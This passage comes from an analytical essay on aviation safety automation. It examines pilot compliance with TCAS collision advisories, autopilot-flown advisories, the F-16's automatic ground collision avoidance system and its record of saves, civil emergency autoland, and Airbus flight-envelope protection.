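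The level-off results show no such pattern, and crews who kept climbing against the order had the largest average separation. In one such case the crew complied more than 20 seconds late, and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart. This is probably because many of these aircraft would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart under their clearances even without the TCAS order, and their crews may have suspected this.

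Another part of the data supports the pilots' view that many RAs would have resolved themselves. Between 8 and 12 seconds after a climb order, the conflict ended in 16 of the 44 cases where the crew was following the order, 24 of the 61 where the response was weak and 13 of the 35 where there was no response. These proportions are almost the same, so the crew's response probably had little to do with how quickly the alert ended in most of these brief encounters.

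The researchers wrote that their radar study was "not well placed" to determine whether disobedience reduced safety. It contains no collisions and can't show what would have happened if each crew had acted differently. Simulations are still the better evidence for obedience because they compare different responses to the same encounter. The radar study shows how far real crews fall short of the simulated ones.

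### The reasons pilots give

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots in 2017 because earlier estimates of the share of RAs that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%. SKYbrary's summary, *TCAS RA Survey*, reports that 3,800 pilots from 90 countries answered questions about the previous five years. About 36% had received an RA. Of those, about 15% had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow the RA or flew it differently than ordered. Allowing for pilots who had received several RAs, the analysts estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of RAs.

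The survey's estimate is much lower than the failure rate on radar, but a pilot who responds a little late or too gently will probably remember having followed the RA. The lenient radar method found no response, or a wrong one, in about 10% of cases, which is close to the survey's estimate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the survey was worldwide and voluntary, and pilots who remembered an awkward event may have been keener to answer or less willing to admit to it.

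The most common reason for not following an RA was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye (45% of cases). In another 15%, the RA ended before the crew could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground.

The analysts thought up to 38% of the cases might have been legitimate. In 14% of all cases, the crew cited terrain, a more urgent warning or the aircraft's performance, all of which fall under ICAO's safety exception. In another 24%, the crew cited a very short RA, a false RA or closely spaced runways. Accepting false RAs as an excuse is questionable, since a crew can seldom recognise one at the time.

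At every altitude, visual contact was the leading reason pilots in the survey gave for not following an RA. But nearly half of the RAs they reported not following occurred below 3,000 feet, whereas only 3% of the RAs that required a change of vertical speed in Drozdowski and Michalski's data were that low. The survey therefore can't explain much of the poor compliance in the radar study. Above 29,000 feet, crews correctly flew only 4 of 28 climb orders by the strict test, and we do not know why.

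SKYbrary describes two incidents from 2011 that show why the reasons matter. In November, a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend despite an RA to climb, while its crew kept the other aircraft in sight. That aircraft, also a 757, was following its own RA to descend, and its TCAS had to reverse the RA to a climb. The Finnair crew could not tell what the other aircraft would do next just by watching it.

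In June of that year, over Switzerland, the crew of a small Hahn Air business jet received an RA to climb but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed an Airbus A319 at a distance of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. This repeated the mistake made over Überlingen, although ICAO had changed its procedures eight years before the Hahn Air incident. Both pilots were experienced managers at the company, whose own procedures told them to follow the RA. Investigators found no explanation for what they did.

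Training is one way to improve pilots' responses to RAs. In the survey, pilots who had trained without advance warning of an RA tended to react better to real ones. But only about 30% had practised RAs that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which are among the most demanding. Among pilots whose crew did not follow an RA, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

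### Pilots and automation in a simulator

Experiments at Georgia Tech tested whether automation would help. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots in a flight simulator with a full version of TCAS. A controller guided the pilots through heavy traffic towards Dallas-Fort Worth, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

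On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of each RA's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. As in the radar study, the result depends greatly on how strictly compliance is defined. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

Pritchett and Fleming also tested a function that let the autopilot carry out RAs. It increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which TCAS tells the crew to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Such an order can look plainly wrong on a traffic display. Pilots may have seen the autopilot start towards the other aircraft, disconnected it and then done something else.

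Other results from the programme fit that explanation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which pilots let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) also found better compliance overall, but pilots disengaged the function in some of the situations in which they had historically disobeyed RAs when flying manually.

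Once the conflict was over, pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned, because the automatic function had replaced those settings. The mode it switched to was also not always suitable for returning to the clearance.

These experiments could vary the automation and the traffic, which no study of real flights can do. But pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, and nobody is in danger. The instruction to use their best judgement may also have encouraged them to depart from the RA more often than an airline would tolerate. The 68% is therefore a poor estimate of compliance in service. The experiments are more useful for showing which situations led pilots to take over.

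### How AP/FD TCAS flies an RA

Airbus developed AP/FD TCAS after Überlingen to prevent incorrect or excessive reactions by crews. The function links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, and it works in these steps:

1. A traffic advisory arms the TCAS mode, and the word "TCAS" appears in blue among the autopilot modes on the pilots' displays. The pilot who is flying calls out "TCAS blue" and checks that the automatic thrust control is on.
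2. An RA engages the mode. The function aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits, shown in green on the vertical speed scale.
3. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre while the pilot checks that the vertical speed reaches the green zone. A pilot who would rather fly by hand follows the flight director's bars, which appear automatically if they were off.
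4. When the conflict is over, the function returns the aircraft towards the altitude the crew had previously selected, at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot then chooses a suitable mode or vertical speed to comply with the controller's instructions.

The crew can return to the ordinary procedure at any time by disconnecting the autopilot and flight director and flying by the green zone. They must do so if the mode fails to engage. A pilot who disagrees with the RA can still disobey it, but now has to disconnect the autopilot first.

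That small change in the default may matter a great deal. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. Airbus makes both aircraft and did not state how many RAs it had analysed. There may have been few, since at the European rate of about one RA every 6,600 flight hours, 130,000 ten-hour flights would produce only about 200. Leaving the autopilot on is not quite the same as complying, but it should normally lead to a correct response.

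All A350s and A380s have the function. Roughly a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft used it in 2021, and the share is probably higher now because every new one has it. Airbus noted that many of the aircraft not using it already had the necessary equipment, and their airlines only needed to activate it.

Pilots who fly mixed fleets have to know both procedures and check which one applies to the aircraft they are flying. AP/FD TCAS may also be out of order, so airlines still need to train crews to fly RAs by hand. If automation makes hand-flown RAs rarer, crews will depend more on that training.

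Airbus has also tried to prevent the RAs that pilots find least convincing. If a traffic advisory occurs as an aircraft approaches its assigned level, a function called TCAP makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent earlier, so TCAS usually does not issue a level-off order. TCAP takes no decision away from the crew, since the aircraft still goes to the altitude they selected. Airbus has fitted it to all A320-family aircraft built since early 2021 and to some other aircraft.

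### What the SESAR simulation found

In 2011 the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Commission's agency for air traffic research, published a study of what would happen if aircraft of all makes responded automatically. Its engineers used a statistical model of encounters in European airspace, together with models of altimeter errors, pilots and autopilots. Airbus was among the organisations that reviewed and approved the report.

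In the reference case, no aircraft responded automatically. A fifth of pilots ignored their RAs (30% below 5,000 feet and 10% above), and the rest responded with exactly the delay and acceleration TCAS is designed for. With TCAS, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 32.3% of the risk without it. This risk ratio rose only slightly, to 33.2%, when the engineers gave the responding pilots the more varied delays and accelerations seen in recorded flights.

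They then added automatic responses under two opposite assumptions. In one, pilots who had ignored RAs still did so, perhaps by disconnecting the autopilot, and automation changed only how the others responded. In the other, every pilot let the autopilot carry out the RA. These are the risk ratios with automatic responses on every aircraft that has TCAS, at an acceleration of 0.25 g:

| Delay before the autopilot responds | Pilots who ignored RAs still do | All RAs flown automatically |
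|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a four-second delay, full use of the function reduced the risk ratio by 19.8 percentage points, from 32.3% to 12.5%. Only 1.4 of those points came from the autopilot's quicker and more consistent flying. The other 18.4, or 93% of the gain, came from aircraft whose pilots would otherwise have ignored the RA. With the more realistic pilots as the baseline, that share is still 89%. The main benefit of automation is therefore that it carries out RAs pilots would not have followed, as the SESAR engineers also concluded.

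Automation made the risk higher than in the reference case when the autopilot took seven seconds to respond and compliance did not improve. This was partly because the delay also applied when TCAS strengthened or reversed a resolution advisory. TCAS is designed for a response two and a half seconds after such a change, so a seven-second delay uses up much of the remaining time. The engineers therefore recommended a delay of four seconds or less.

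If only half of the aircraft responded automatically, again after four seconds, the risk ratio was 22.0% with full compliance and 31.5% without full compliance. Even partial adoption would therefore help considerably, but only if it changed how the disobedient pilots responded.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that pilots would let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. The Georgia Tech results suggest that some would disconnect it in the situations where they now disobey. If half of the pilots who now disobey did so, the risk ratio would probably be roughly midway between the two results, at about 22%. The 91% in Airbus's analysis is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many of those crews would have ignored the RA without the function. The simulation also assumes that the autopilot is always available, but crews are more likely to be flying by hand below 5,000 feet, where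 pilots disobey most.

The split between compliance and accuracy also depends on how the engineers defined compliance. Their simulated pilots either ignored an RA or responded to it. In radar data, weak responses were more than three times as common as no response. The realistic version of the model did include some weak responses, with vertical speeds as low as 730 feet per minute, but its figures came from a 2005 analysis. If weak responses are more common than the model assumed, an autopilot's accurate flying could bring a larger benefit than the simulation suggests.

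A smaller part of the study looks at aircraft near their maximum altitude, where crews may refuse to climb because they doubt the aircraft can. In one simulated encounter, an aircraft at 37,000 feet met another climbing from below, whose crew ignored its RA. A normal response by the upper aircraft separated the two vertically by 600 feet, and a weak climb of 1,000 feet per minute still separated them by 500. When the engineers set TCAS not to order a climb, the two aircraft met at the same height. The engineers tried only a few such encounters, but the results suggest that crews should climb even if they can manage only part of the climb ordered.

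The engineers also tried giving the autopilot a larger role. They made TCAS wait three seconds longer before issuing an RA, and had the autopilot respond two seconds after the RA. The manoeuvre therefore began at the same moment as it would if a pilot took five seconds to respond to today's TCAS. The risk ratio fell by about 60% from the reference case, almost as much as with the best of the other settings. 7% fewer aircraft received an RA, and 41% fewer received a complicated series of them. The wait made a few encounters worse. In one, the delay caused TCAS to choose a different manoeuvre, which reduced the vertical separation from 1,200 feet to 50.

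Fewer unnecessary RAs would remove one of pilots' best reasons for distrusting TCAS. But the later warning would also leave pilots less time to fly the manoeuvre themselves if they disconnected the autopilot. At low altitude, TCAS now gives as little as 15 seconds' warning, which leaves a pilot flying by hand about ten seconds after the standard five-second delay. The later warning would leave seven.

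## Automatic ground collision avoidance: flight tests and recorded saves

Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter when the pilot has less than a second left to start pulling up and still miss the ground. Its designers gave it that authority because many of the pilots it protects are unconscious, disoriented or too absorbed in a target to respond to a warning. Cockpit recordings of some recoveries make it fairly clear what would have happened without the system. There is little evidence of this kind for the TCAS rule.

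### Why warnings did not stop the crashes

A fighter pilot can fly a properly working aircraft into the ground for several reasons. A hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain and can cause unconsciousness within seconds, sometimes without the usual narrowing of vision beforehand. In cloud or darkness, a pilot can lose track of which way is up and pull towards the ground while trying to climb. A pilot diving at a target on the ground can watch it for too long and pull out too late.

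Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, has put ground collisions at roughly half of F-16 losses. The 26% figure may include other aircraft types, since Lockheed Martin's wording is ambiguous. Both sources put the share of pilot deaths at 75%. That share is high because a pilot who doesn't know a crash is coming has no reason to eject.

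The Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Defense Department study of 2005–06 came to the same conclusion about fighters and attack aircraft.

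A warning only helps a pilot who is conscious, understands it and then flies the right manoeuvre. The early systems also warned too often. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) saw this as the main limitation of the technology, because pilots soon learned to ignore the warnings and some switched the systems off.

Warnings had worked better elsewhere. Niedober and colleagues credited them with significantly reducing terrain crashes across aviation, but thought they had reached diminishing returns. The unchanged accident rate in fighters doesn't prove that warnings saved nobody there, since the flying may have become more dangerous over the same years. But after six attempts, the Air Force had little reason to expect much from another.

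### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite navigation and the aircraft's motion sensors determine its position on that map. The software scans the terrain around the aircraft's predicted path and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.

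As long as this recovery path clears the terrain, Auto GCAS does nothing, however steep the dive. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Earlier systems judged danger by height above the ground, which works badly for a fighter. If speed stays constant, the height an aircraft loses in a steady 5 g pull-up is:

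height lost = (speed² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ 4]

At 450 knots, an aircraft loses about 1,270 feet pulling out of a 45-degree dive, but only about 150 feet pulling out of a 15-degree dive. A real recovery needs more height, because the aircraft must first roll upright and build up the pull. An alert at 1,300 feet would come barely in time for the steep dive and far too early for the shallow one.

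The designers therefore measured danger in time. In flight tests in 1997, they and their Swedish partners, who had joined the year before, tested how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards terrain at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The earliest acceptable start was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

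Engineers used those 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. The map, the aircraft's estimated position and its predicted recovery path are all slightly wrong, and each error means that the recovery must start a little earlier. If this extra time adds up to less than 1.5 seconds, the aircraft can clear the ground without a manoeuvre that the pilot finds premature. According to Burns, the team designed Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds to spare. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft loses about 430 feet in 0.8 seconds.

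Acting so late also limits how much authority the pilot loses. A pilot who meant to pull out has normally done so by then, and one who hasn't could rarely react in time. But the recovery then depends on accurate data, because little height remains to absorb a larger error.

As the aircraft nears the point of automatic recovery, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. The pilot also gets an audible warning. During the recovery, the pilot can pull harder than 5 g or override the manoeuvre. Pilots can also switch the system off in flight, so its protection depends on their being willing to leave it on.

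### Three requirements in order of priority

The designers ranked their requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, sets them out:

1. Do no harm. Auto GCAS must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, use weapons against ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation.
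3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing ground collisions comes last in the system's priorities because a fighter spends almost all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, so even a rare fault in normal flight could do more harm than the system prevents. Pilots who found the system a nuisance would also switch it off, as they had with the warnings.

This order means accepting that some aircraft will still crash. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 terrain crashes, but the proportion prevented in service could be lower, for instance if pilots switch the system off.

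### Thirty years of development

Work began in 1984 on a research F-16. The first version covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres, and it measured height above the ground with a radar altimeter, which gives little information about a hill ahead. Engineers added a digital map between 1990 and 1992, and in 1998 they tested a version that covered the full range. Shapiro reports that the last research programme ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

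Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports just over 141 hours of flying, which works out to about one recovery every five minutes. The testers repeated typical F-16 accidents to see whether the system would prevent them. They also flew low to check for unnecessary recoveries. On the final flight, a Lockheed engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering an unnecessary recovery.

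These tests are good evidence that the recovery works. If the 1,670 recoveries had been a random sample of real emergencies, the absence of failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But the testers chose the situations, and a real emergency could include something they had not thought of.

The tests are much weaker evidence about how often harmful or unnecessary activations occur. Even if there had been none in 141 hours, that would only rule out a rate higher than about one every 47 hours, and a rate of one every 47 hours would be intolerable in service. Confidence that such activations would be rare had to come from the design, the earlier experiments and, eventually, experience in service.

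Several things delayed the system. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR notes that 1980s data storage was inadequate for operational aircraft. By 1996 the Air Force had no money left for further development, so the team looked for a foreign partner. Poor statistics also held the programme back. Shapiro writes that it stopped in the 1990s because of data on crashes caused by disorientation. Colonel Pete Mapes, a physician and pilot, reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found that the study he had received did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it.

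Mapes obtained the hours and checked the accident reports. He concluded that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He also estimated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft. In the same year the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and the 2005–06 study found that fighters could meet that target only with Auto GCAS. NLR thought the financial savings finally persuaded the Pentagon.

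The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the 1980s version could not have done the job, but the delay after 1998 is harder to defend. In 2001 a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their F-16 flew into the ground. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the commander of George's old squadron later said Auto GCAS could have saved them. Two more F-16 pilots died in similar crashes in the last two months of 2014. A colleague who knew both pilots, and who had been saved by Auto GCAS, thought it might have prevented their deaths too.

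Older F-16s have analogue flight computers and need extra hardware to run the software. Taiwan is still waiting for that hardware. After one of its upgraded F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force wrote to the US Air Force chief of staff to ask for faster work. The 自由時報 newspaper article *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the completion date has slipped from 2026 to 2028 because the system depends on a new flight computer.

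The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Aviation Today. The programme office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

The US Navy has been slower to adopt Auto GCAS. Its Super Hornets already had a terrain warning system. In its 2026 budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy acknowledged that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". Congress had called for safety improvements to these aircraft in a fiscal 2019 law, but Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* found that the Navy did little in response for years. In October 2024 a Growler, the electronic-warfare version of the Super Hornet, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both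 crew members. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy now plans to fit the system to both types.

### Whether pilots trust it

Because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, the Air Force needed to know whether they would accept it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of the system. The pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. They also liked the chevrons, which let them anticipate a recovery, and the manoeuvre, which matched how they had learned to recover by hand.

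Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers from the programme how much automation they would accept, on a scale from 1 (the human does the work) to 10 (the computer does everything and decides whether to tell the human). Of the engineers, 80% chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the human. So did 65% of the test pilots who answered the same question.

Test pilots and engineers are not typical users, and some had helped to develop the system. Two later studies examined operational pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in the fleet. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how they used it. A survey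 can't show which caused the other, or whether pilots relied on the system too much.

Too much trust could be dangerous. Pilots who expect a rescue might fly lower or more aggressively, and the chevrons would show them how far they could go. Lyons and colleagues pointed out that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did before, and wanted further research on this. If that assumption is wrong, the system could save some pilots from dangers they would otherwise have avoided, and the count of saves would overstate its benefit.

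### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn that reached more than 8 g. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, watched from another F-16 as the student's aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. O'Sullivan repeatedly radioed "Two recover". According to Shapiro, the student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground.

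The aircraft then rolled upright and began a 5 g climb. The student remembered waking to the sound of his instructor's voice, feeling confused for about a second and seeing the ground approach very fast. He pulled back on the stick, but Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery.

O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. They worked it out after the flight from the head-up display recording. The Air Force later declassified the video, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

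The evidence that the system saved this pilot is very strong. Unlike another aircraft, the ground could not move out of the way. An unconscious pilot could not have been planning a late recovery, and the system acts so late that a later pull-up would probably have failed. To reach a similar conclusion about a TCAS encounter, investigators have to estimate how two crews would otherwise have flown.

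It is less certain that the system saved pilots who were conscious. The first such case, in November 2014, involved a pilot in a steep dive to fire at a ground target. He helped with the recovery and pulled 7 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives two heights for the recovery, just over 500 feet and 1,680 feet, so it is unclear from the published account how close he came to crashing. He might have pulled up without help, but given the timing of the system, he probably wouldn't have done so soon enough.

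### What the count of saves can show

By the latest count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, gave these figures at a conference where she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December.

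The count may be out of date. Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on an undated web page. By July 2020, AFRL had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, so if the count is current, there were only two more saves in the following six years, a surprisingly sharp drop. Pilots may have become more careful or flown less, or the public total may not have been updated. The total also covers only F-16s, although the F-35 has had the system since 2019.

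The developer and the operator count the saves, and both benefit from a high number. Recordings make it unlikely that they invented any, but someone still has to judge which recoveries were real saves and which were merely late manoeuvres. An independent review of every recording would be better evidence than the few cases the Air Force has publicised.

In 2016 the Air Force predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. The count of pilots saved passed that number within six years of the system entering service. Either the prediction was too cautious or the count includes some pilots who would have survived anyway.

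With just over 600 equipped F-16s, 10 saves in about six years is roughly one per 350 aircraft-years of service. The actual rate was probably a little higher, because the Air Force did not equip them all at once. The designers put "do no harm" first because even one crash caused by the system per 350 aircraft-years would have cancelled its benefit.

A fair assessment therefore also needs the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, the number of harmful activations and the flight hours over which all these events occurred. Neither Lockheed Martin nor AFRL publishes those figures with its count of saves. The number of saves can't establish the claim by Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot working for AFRL, that the problem of ground collisions is "essentially solved" for the newer F-16s.

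There is some evidence that Auto GCAS is imperfect. Thuloweit mentions that in 2016 the test squadron was still working to fix problems found in service, but does not describe them. In a study for the FAA, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) write that some nuisance activations are to be expected on military aircraft, and that every such safety system has some chance of causing harm. Their team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35.

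LeClair and colleagues also state that the system significantly reduced the rate at which fighters crashed into terrain, which warnings had failed to do. A fall in the crash rate is better evidence than a count of saves, because the rate also includes crashes the system failed to prevent or caused.

The case for letting Auto GCAS take control is still strong, particularly when the pilot is unconscious and can neither exercise judgement nor respond to a warning. When the pilot is awake, the case depends more on how rare mistaken recoveries are, and there is much less public evidence on that.

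### Collisions between fighters

Mid-air collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL has also developed an automatic system to prevent these collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which completed successful flight tests in 2017.

Avoiding another fighter is harder than avoiding the ground, because both aircraft are moving and a pull-up may be the wrong response. The system can select from nine manoeuvres. One pushes the nose down, seven combine a roll with a pull, and one locks the pilot's controls so that the aircraft holds its course until the danger has passed. As with TCAS, the two aircraft exchange messages to coordinate compatible manoeuvres, but no pilot has to carry them out. The combined system must also avoid steering an aircraft into the ground to miss another aircraft, or into another aircraft to miss the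 ground.

The Air Force had not put Auto ICAS into service when AFRL reported on it after the 2017 tests. The test aircraft communicated through fighter training pods, but AFRL found that link unsuitable for general use, so the system needs a fast, encrypted replacement. AFRL was also working with Britain on a version for the F-35, with flight tests planned for summer 2022, but expected the same data link problem. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the combined system as developed but does not mention any use in service.

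Even a suitable link between fighters would not prevent every collision. In July 2015 an F-16 on a training flight hit a civilian Cessna and killed both people in it. A light aircraft without the link could not have coordinated a manoeuvre with the fighter.

Research on automatic limits continues. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), for example, describes work with a research F-16 called VISTA. It uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a moving system within a region defined as safe.

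### Civil emergency autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland also takes over from a pilot who may be incapacitated, but it controls the aircraft for the rest of the flight. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a guarded button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts. It uses terrain, obstacle and weather data to pick an airport, then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It also warns controllers and other traffic by radio. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and by June 2026 it was on more than 2,000 aircraft, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

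The emergency system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but they chose to let the system finish the flight because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft.

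This shows that Autoland can complete a real flight in difficult conditions. It doesn't show that the system saved two lives, since the pilots might well have landed safely themselves. The transfer of authority also differed from the one over Arizona, because these pilots could judge the situation, had time to think and decided to leave the automation in control.

Light aircraft could eventually have Auto GCAS too. LeClair and colleagues based their proposals for certifying it on 53 flights (61.3 hours) with an experimental version connected to a commercial autopilot. It avoided the terrain in reconstructions of real accidents and produced few nuisance activations. Civil autopilots normally pull less than 2 g, so the aircraft has to start its escape earlier than a fighter would. The test version partly compensated by considering several escape routes, whereas a fighter's system has only the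 straight pull-up. LeClair and colleagues would require the pilot to be able to disconnect the system immediately, in case it activated by mistake. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software, which its developers would have to correct before certification.

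## Flight-envelope protection: accident rates and disputed cases

Flight-envelope protection applies throughout a flight, but few pilots ever reach its limits. Evans (1999) writes in *Safety in Avionics* that an Airbus with working protections lets the pilot pull 2.5 g, while an ordinary airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. Airbus credits the protections with cutting loss-of-control accidents by about 90%. Much of that reduction is probably real, but an older dispute remains over whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits in an emergency.

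### Normal law and its limits

Airbus calls the usual mode of its flight-control software normal law. In this mode, moving the sidestick forward or back sets a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in steady level flight. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft holds its flight path and trims itself. Moving the stick sideways sets the roll rate.

The limits are much the same on all of Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners. Most of these figures come from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380 and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350:

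| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load, flaps in | +2.5 g to −1 g |
| Load, flaps out | +2 g to 0 g |
| Pitch | 30° nose up to 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° either way, or 45° above the maximum operating speed |
| Speed | The pilot can't push the aircraft beyond its maximum design speed |
| Angle of attack | Slightly below the stall |

The limits on bank and load are related. A level turn at 66 degrees of bank requires 2.5 g, and a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit. If the pilot releases the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back towards 33.

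The 2.5 g limit comes from the load that regulations require an airliner's structure to carry in service. The structure must also withstand 50% more, 3.75 g, without breaking. A hard limit at 2.5 g prevents the pilot from using any of that reserve.

### Pulling the stick fully back near a stall

When an Airbus in level flight gradually loses speed, normal law keeps trimming the aircraft to hold its path, so the stick does not get heavier as it would in an older airliner. The FAA thought this removed a useful cue and required the A380 to give its crew some other indication of low speed, thrust and height.

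If the pilot keeps pulling, the software responds in three steps, which FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, written for a flight-simulator project, describes:

1. At an angle of attack called alpha prot, automatic trimming stops and the autopilot disconnects. The stick now sets an angle of attack instead of a load, and the nose tends to drop unless the pilot holds it up.
2. At a larger angle, called alpha floor, the automatic thrust system applies go-around thrust.
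3. With the stick fully back, the angle can increase only as far as alpha max. The pilot can't stall the aircraft by pulling.

Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) explains that test pilots find the stalling angle in flight and then set the three thresholds. It tells airline crews who need to avoid terrain or another aircraft to pull fully back "as necessary, without any limitation". In an airliner with conventional controls, the pilot has to pull until the stall warning shakes the column and then hold the aircraft at that point while the speed, thrust and control forces change.

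The software controls the wing's angle of attack, but it can't give the aircraft energy it doesn't have. At alpha max, the highest angle of attack the software allows, an aircraft with little thrust sinks however hard the pilot pulls back.

### How failures remove the protections

Airbus says normal law remains active after any single failure. After certain double or triple failures, the software changes to alternate law, which lacks some or all of the protections. The A380 keeps its load limit in alternate law, for example, but an aircraft that has lost its angle-of-attack protection can stall. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces without these protections. If all electrical power fails, an A320 crew can still use the trim wheel and rudder pedals.

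Crews therefore have to change their habits at a difficult moment. A pilot who could safely pull the stick fully back a minute earlier must now take care not to exceed the aircraft's limits. Airbus tells crews to treat any stall warning as real and start the recovery procedure at once, because the warning may mean the protection has gone.

Airbus has since tried to narrow the gap between the two modes. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a pitch limit that works in alternate law and delays a stall if the pilot holds the nose up too long. About 20% of the A320 family had it at the start of 2026, and no A330 did. The same programme lets the autopilot keep working after more kinds of system failure, and Airbus reports that such failures now disconnect it 70% less often. Another addition estimates airspeed from the angle of attack, weight and load when the normal measurements are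 lost or unreliable. This happens often enough that the function activates more than once a day across the fleet.

### Boeing's soft limits

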